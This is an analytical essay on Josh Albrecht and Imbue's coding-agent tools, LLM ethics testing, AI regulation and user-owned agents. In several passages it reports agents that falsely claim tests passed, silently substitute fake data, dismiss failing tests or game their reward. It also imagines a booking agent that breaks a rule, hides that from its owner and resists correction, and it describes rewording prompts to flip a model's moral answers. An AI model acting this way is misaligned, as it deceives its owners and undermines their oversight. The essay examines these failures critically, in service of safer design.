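Albrecht's 2023 hopes for task decomposition were only partly met. Blackberry applied the same idea to software, with a person splitting up the work. Breaking a job into parts proved useful, but models learned to do it themselves.

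By June 2025, Albrecht was giving developers similar advice, telling them not to work on problems such as handling very long inputs or cutting costs, because better models and agents would solve most of them within three to 24 months. But his own method included changing an agent's system prompt to force it to plan, which looks like the sort of scaffolding that better models make unnecessary.

Other parts of the method should last longer. However good a model is, someone has to tell it what the shop decided about vouchers, and its report that the tests passed is no substitute for running them. In *Vet*, Laack (2026) describes agents that silently swap in fake data when they get stuck, or claim that tests passed without running them. Vet therefore checks the agent's conversation against the user's goal, in addition to the code. A better model may mislead people less often, but they will still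 need evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

Sculptor's current features fit this division. Imbue describes one command that asks the user questions and turns the answers into a specification, and another that writes tests that reproduce a bug before trying to fix it.

### What happened when Sculptor launched

Albrecht launched Sculptor in autumn 2025 as a safer way to run several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He told readers in *Show HN*, posted to the forum Hacker News under the username thejash, that they could "just tell Claude to keep running the code until it actually works".

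Albrecht is less cheerful about the launch in "A more radical Imbue", his January 2026 essay in Imbue's newsletter about reorganising the company. In early 2025, he and his colleagues worried that they would never ship a product or that nobody would use it. They worked late and added "lots of features (and bugs)". People kept using Sculptor week after week despite the bugs, but the team then had to fix those bugs while adding features to keep up with a fast-changing market. Over the winter holidays, he and Qiu separately concluded that Imbue had lost its way among feature roadmaps, performance targets and managers.

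He proposed that staff suggest their own projects and that one person make or delegate every decision on each. By March, a team of the same size was working on a dozen projects instead of one. Albrecht doesn't say how many of Sculptor's bugs came from code that agents wrote, so we can't judge from his essay how well his method worked. Even with these tools and ideas, though, the company still needed whole weeks for fixing bugs.

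### A hundred agents and one reviewer

One of the new projects was mngr (short for "manager"), a free tool Imbue launched in April 2026 for running many coding agents at once. A developer can use it to start one agent for every unreliable test, or one for every rule in a style guide. It works with agents from different companies, on a laptop or on rented computers.

Each agent runs in tmux, an old program that keeps a text window open after its user disconnects. To send an agent a message, mngr just pastes text into the window. Albrecht gave two reasons for this at a launch event that Schwentker attended and described in *Field report from Imbue's Hayes Valley office, San Francisco* (2026). He said that simple code breaks less often, and that models already know how to use tmux from their training but would have to learn a new messaging system.

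The same simplicity helps people inspect the work. Imbue's *Usefully run hundreds of Claudes in parallel with mngr* (2026) describes a command that lists the agents and marks any that are waiting for a person. Other commands open an agent's window, show its past messages or let the user browse its files, even after it has gone offline.

*A case study in testing with 100+ of Claude agents in parallel* (2026) describes how Imbue tried this on mngr's own tutorial. An agent turned the examples into tests, and a simple script checked that it hadn't missed any. Each test then got its own agent, which fixed whatever was failing or, if the test already passed, tried to make it more realistic. An agent that couldn't make progress reported that it was blocked.

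Finally, another agent combined the results. It grouped improvements to tests and documents, since they were rarely controversial. It ranked the changes to mngr itself by importance and kept them separate so that a person could review and undo each one. Imbue gives no figures for how many changes its reviewers rejected or how many mistakes they missed.

Human effort now goes into reviewing code. Albrecht told the April audience that thirty agents produce thirty pull requests, which take longer to review than to write. Qiu said he had been shipping 10,000 lines of code a day. To read all of it in eight hours, he would have to spend only about three seconds on each line.

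Other teams have the same problem. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites figures showing that the median time spent on a review rose by 441.5% and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. He warns that the companies behind the research he cites sell products in this market.

In January 2025, before running this many agents was practical, Albrecht had argued for keeping a human in the loop. According to Imbue's *Keeping humans in the loop* (2025), he thought fully automatic systems often gave users a poor experience, and he wanted engineers and subject experts to keep guiding or checking the work. He still saw a need for human direction in April 2026. When someone asked whether agents could run a company, he said they could, but it depended on the outcome you wanted: "Agents can be really good at running Enron, probably better than the people."

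With a hundred agents, however, a person mostly sees what other agents have sorted and ranked. If the sorting agent misjudges a change, the reviewer may never look at it closely. Imbue recommends letting agents skip difficult repairs and leave them to people. That makes good use of a reviewer's time as long as agents can tell when a problem is beyond their ability, which Sonnet couldn't do when it dismissed the failed colour test.

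Albrecht also hoped in 2025 that scientists and other people who don't program would create their own software, and Imbue is now developing *Studio* for non-technical users. Most of them won't be able to judge code by reading it, but they can tell whether a delivery charge disappears when it should. For them, the tests written in ordinary language may therefore matter more than any code review.

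## What has he said about AI safety, regulation and control of AI?

In 2022, Albrecht and his Imbue colleagues Ellie Kitanidis and Abraham Fetterman wrote *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics and safety*. They got a language model to outperform people on a test of everyday morality, but argued that nobody should rely on it for moral decisions. Albrecht also discussed the paper in the Data Skeptic podcast episode *Do LLMs Make Ethical Choices*.

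### A high score on ethics

The test was part of ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. In the section on common-sense morality, a narrator describes doing something and the model labels the action as clearly wrong or not. In an invented example, "I fed my neighbour's dog while she was away" is fine, but "I fed my neighbour's dog chocolate while she was away" is wrong because chocolate poisons dogs.

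With a new way of prompting GPT-3, the three researchers got higher accuracy than people had managed. But the model's mistakes followed different patterns from human ones, which made it easy to write scenarios that it got wrong, often just by adjusting an existing one. Simple rewordings could change its answers, as Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Josh Albrecht*, a profile based on Albrecht's published work, also notes. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some examples. When the researchers asked for an explanation, the model often produced an alarming defence of something unethical.

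An average score doesn't show this weakness because each test question is worded in only one way. Suppose a model gets 95% of scenarios right, but each harmless rewording has a 10% chance of changing its answer. Someone who wants permission to do something wrong can keep rephrasing the request. If the effect of each rewording is independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one changed answer.

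The score also means less than "super-human" suggests. Hired annotators supplied the right answers in ETHICS, so a model that beats people on it is better at predicting what those annotators would say, which is useful but isn't the same as having better moral judgement.

GPT-3 is now very old, but later models had the same problem. Translation is one kind of rewording, and *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, cites research showing that models often gave inconsistent answers to the same moral question in different languages. They reasoned better in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese than in Hindi or Swahili, and did much worse on dilemmas than on simpler cases.

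Cheung, Maier and Lieder found something closer to Albrecht's result in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so a user might be told "no" both when asking whether to report a colleague and when asking whether to keep quiet. People didn't show this bias. The researchers traced it to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so making a model more polite and helpful did not make its moral advice more consistent.

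*A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) compared newer models, also found biased answers and hazardous instructions, and called for more human oversight. These results show that the weakness lasted well beyond GPT-3. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the results don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 change their answers.

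### Reading the public's comments

A year after the ethics paper, Albrecht offered what he called "the opposite version", a case in which careful people could use language models well. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, had asked the public for comments on AI. Organisations, agencies and many individuals replied. Imbue wanted to know what worried them without making someone read every comment.

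Albrecht described the method on The Cognitive Revolution. He and his colleagues broke the problem into specific questions and had language models answer each one for every comment. People answered the same questions for a smaller sample of the comments. The team compared the two sets of answers to see how often the models were wrong and whether they were biased.

Many of the commenters were pessimistic, and a larger share of them were artists than in the general population. They often raised copyright infringement and the effect of AI on their own livelihoods. Others worried about privacy, misinformation or AI with the wrong values, and some wanted regulation. Albrecht warned that the commenters had chosen to take part, so their views didn't represent the whole population.

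Checking a sample works better for findings about common concerns than for those about rare ones. If half the comments mention copyright, a sample of 100 contains about 50 examples, enough to show whether the model recognises them. If 1% mention another worry, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no examples of it. The team could then report excellent agreement between people and the model without having tested the model on that worry.

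Albrecht said the team checked whether the answers correlated, but correlation can miss a consistent bias. If people rated the pessimism of three comments as 1, 2 and 3, and the model rated them as 3, 4 and 5, the correlation would be perfect, yet the model's ratings would make the public look much more pessimistic. He said the team also looked for bias, but he gave no figures for either check in the interview.

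Even so, the task suits an unreliable model much better than moral decisions do. Misreading one comment barely changes a percentage, and a person can go back and read the comment. Imbue's team also used the analysis to try out its models and question-answering agents. Its goal that quarter was to build tools that its staff would seriously use.

### Does AI need its own regulator?

In the same interview, Albrecht called his approach to safety and regulation "a very practical engineering one". The UK had just held its AI Safety Summit, which Qiu attended but Albrecht did not, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. Albrecht found both "a lot more reasonable and measured" than he had expected. He liked their emphasis on measuring what models can do and on reducing specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological harm.

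Albrecht thought the agencies already working on those dangers should consider what new models change, then improve their defences accordingly. He didn't want a "big blanket new agency" or an overhaul of everything, partly because he thought society should handle cybersecurity and biological safety well anyway. A hospital that fixes a hole in its network is safer whether or not an attacker uses a language model.

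Labenz agreed that a new agency would be premature, but said AI might create an extreme risk that no existing agency is responsible for. Albrecht replied that the summit had focused on such longer-term risks. He found the international cooperation encouraging, "because nobody wants to go extinct", and noted that even China was willing to take part.

That reply shows that governments had a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't answer the question of which agency is responsible for what. An agency responsible for disease can check whether a model helps people make pathogens, and one responsible for computer networks can check whether it helps people attack those networks. Neither is responsible for checking whether the model would resist being switched off. Even if every government wants to avoid extinction, there may be nobody with the authority to stop a particular training run.

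Later events made the cooperation look more fragile, too. China had joined the US and Britain in signing the summit's declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no binding rules. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Existing agencies can do the detailed work Albrecht wanted only while they have the authority and instructions.

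By December 2026, members of Congress were proposing stronger measures. That month, *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals that would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department for the most advanced AI, with the power to block dangerous models. None has become law. Using an existing department fits Albrecht's 2023 preference better than a separate agency would, but a general power to block models goes well beyond the improvements he had in mind. He was speaking when GPT-4 was the best model available, so we can't tell from his comments what he would think of these bills.

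### Who should own the agent?

Albrecht's 2026 writing focuses more on who controls AI. In his January essay for Imbue, he wrote that he and Qiu had started the company "to give each person more ability to author their lives". He listed "democratizing power" among its aims, along with open software, open agents and open data. In March he co-signed a newsletter introduction in which Imbue argued against leaving the future to "a handful of powerful companies or opaque systems".

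He developed the idea in "Personal Computing 2.0", published on 1 October. According to Antoine Buteau, the essay calls for a new kind of personal computer that actively helps its owner achieve their goals. The owner would stay in charge of the data and software. They could choose between AI providers and take their data with them, so no single lab would control the whole system.

A hotel booking shows why all three kinds of control matter. Suppose a traveller's agent recommends an expensive chain because the agent's maker earns a commission there. If she controls the software, she can find the rule that favours the chain and remove it. If the bias is in the underlying model, she needs to be able to change provider. And if her old provider keeps her travel history and preferences, the new agent will start without them, and she may decide switching isn't worth the trouble.

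Qiu (2025) had already explained the company's reasons at greater length in *Empowering humans in the age of AI*. She wrote that Imbue originally assumed that agents able to automate computer tasks would naturally spread power. She came to think that they could concentrate it instead, because whoever builds an agent controls how it makes decisions for its users. An agent designed for profit might promote sponsored products, sell access to private data or manipulate people's emotions to keep them engaged. She wanted people to build their own alternatives, including agents that filter out unwanted messages from other agents.

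Imbue has started to make such tools. Bouncer filters a user's feed on the social network X, and Cloud in a Bottle helps people run personal software on their own servers. Studio, its product for people who don't program, can combine data from services such as Gmail and Slack. Imbue runs the resulting apps on Cloudflare's servers or the user's own machine.

But an agent can be limited even if the user owns it. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that large platforms can deny personal agents the data they need. The traveller's honest new agent is useless if the hotel sites block it. Better software can't force platforms to give agents access, so Qiu also wants laws that let people get their data out of companies' systems and protect them from other people's agents.

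Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make a similar case from outside Imbue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. Lazar, a philosopher, appeared on Albrecht and Qiu's podcast in 2024. They expect agents controlled by today's dominant platforms to increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They prefer "agent advocates", which users control, and say these will require broad public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own. That last condition is demanding for Imbue, whose product Sculptor began as a way to run Anthropic's Claude. A developer can change everything Sculptor does around Claude, but can't correct how the model itself makes a decision.

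Open software also needs people to maintain it. According to Antoine Buteau, Albrecht complained in an essay on open source that companies benefit from the unpaid work of volunteers, who now also have to review a flood of AI-generated requests. An ecosystem of personal agents would depend on the same volunteers. If they stop fixing security holes, strangers will be able to break into users' software.

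In "Software as bonsai", from March 2026, Albrecht compares the user to a gardener who sets the goals and prunes the results while agents plan, build and test the software. This continues his earlier argument for keeping a human in the loop, but now the person leaves more of the work to agents. In "Why agents matter more than other AI", again by Antoine Buteau's account, he asked how agents will change office work and institutions and who will benefit, and urged people to influence the outcome while they can.

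### An agent you own can still go wrong

Owning an agent doesn't guarantee that it will do what you want. Suppose the traveller has solved her earlier problems by running the software herself, keeping her own data and choosing the model. She tells the agent to find the cheapest room. It finds a hotel with a discount for new customers and books under a false name. Neither she nor any company wanted this. The agent met her stated goal by breaking a rule she hadn't thought to mention.

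Albrecht saw this kind of failure in the Avalon agents, which learned to open doors by jumping about even though he and his colleagues owned them and had designed their reward. In 2023, he told The Cognitive Revolution that one open problem was getting an agent to generalise from a few instructions without letting it "drift too far away from what you want it to do". He added that people would want to know what an agent was doing if it worked for days and spent thousands of dollars on their behalf, and that a chat window was a poor way to show them.

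The problem gets worse as agents become more capable. A weak agent that books under a false name will probably do it clumsily and get caught. A stronger one might predict that its owner would object and leave the name out of its report. Many safety researchers worry about an extreme case in which a system pursues a goal nobody intended and treats human attempts to correct it as obstacles. An owner's right to modify an agent is of little use if the agent can prevent the owner from doing so.

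Part of the confusion comes from the word "aligned". In remarks to an audience, which Imbue published in April 2026, Qiu said she wanted more people to have agents "fully aligned to them", which express their values and not a company's. Her concern is whose goals a developer tries to give an agent. Safety researchers also ask whether anyone can reliably give an agent any goals at all. Open software and portable data help with the first problem but do almost nothing about the second.

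The methods Albrecht recommends for coding agents partly achieve this. Tests, independent reviewers and inspectable records give an owner evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account, and a booking tool could check the name on every reservation. However, someone has to think of the check, and the owner has to look at the results. This is already difficult for professional programmers with a hundred agents, and it will be harder for the non-technical users Imbue hopes to reach.

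Customers' ability to switch AI providers could make AI safer or less safe. If one lab's model starts deceiving people, its customers can leave, which gives the lab a reason to fix the model. But some customers will prefer a model that refuses less and asks fewer questions, and they can leave a careful lab just as easily.

The same freedom helps people who want to do harm. Qiu gives the example of a personal app that protects her grandmother from scam calls in Chinese. Software that makes this app easy to build also makes it easy to build one that places the calls. Her proposed defences, filter agents and legal protection, are reasonable for scams. If criminals make a million calls and the filters stop 99.9% of them, a thousand still get through, which is bad but far better than before. The same success rate would be inadequate against people trying to make a pathogen, because a single success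 could be disastrous. In 2023, Albrecht named biological harm as a danger that deserved specific attention.

Keeping agents in the hands of a few companies would not remove these dangers. A company's agent can also pursue the wrong goal, and its mistake would reach millions of users at once. The company could also abuse its position. But central control does offer one place to correct a fault or cut off a criminal. If users run their own software with a commercial model, the provider can still refuse a request or close an account. It can't do this to people who download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and change.

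So the case for user control is much stronger as a defence against gradually losing power to platforms than as a defence against a dangerous system or a determined attacker. Kapoor and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they want open safety standards alongside broad access. Such standards might require an agent to keep a record its owner can read, or to ask before doing anything irreversible. Someone would have to write and enforce them, which again raises Labenz's question of whose job that is.

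### Could a theory of deep learning help?

Albrecht has long been interested in theory that could explain why a model fails and predict where it will fail next, which tests rarely do. In 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that by theory he meant practical questions about how networks work, not "pointless bounds on parity problems". In April 2026, the Generally Intelligent podcast returned to the subject in an episode called "There will be a scientific theory of deep learning", with Jamie Simon and Daniel Kunin of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Antoine Buteau, Albrecht argued in the episode that understanding how these systems work could give engineering and safety decisions a sounder basis.

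Simon had led Imbue's study of stepwise learning, and Albrecht was also impressed by another of his results, which resembles a conservation law in physics. It concerns kernel methods, an older family of learning systems. Before training starts, the designer of a kernel method fixes a way of measuring how similar any two examples are. This measure determines which patterns in the data the system will find easy, and gives each one a strength, written λ. In the simplest case, the average share of a pattern that the system learns is

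λ / (λ + κ)

where κ is a number that makes all the shares add up to the number of training examples. The system therefore has a fixed budget of learning, and it spends most on the strongest patterns. Here is how it would divide that budget among four patterns, using toy numbers:

| Strength of pattern (λ) | Share learned from 2 examples (κ = 1) | Share learned from 3 examples (κ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
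| 9 | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.67 | 40% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 50% |
| Total | 200% | 300% |

A developer with a formula like this for language models could predict weaknesses before anyone found them by accident. For example, if the difference between ordinary dog food and chocolate were a weak pattern in the training data, the formula would show that the model was likely to miss it and how many more examples it needed to learn it.

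No such formula exists for the leading models. In theory, an infinitely wide neural network behaves like a kernel method, so the mathematics applies to it. But Albrecht pointed out that real, finite-width networks work better than infinite ones because they change their measure of similarity as they learn. Researchers call this feature learning, and he said the field didn't yet know exactly what it was. The best-understood part of the theory therefore omits much of what makes modern AI capable. A safety theory would also have to cover how an agent uses the features it has learned, including whether it reports the false name on the booking.
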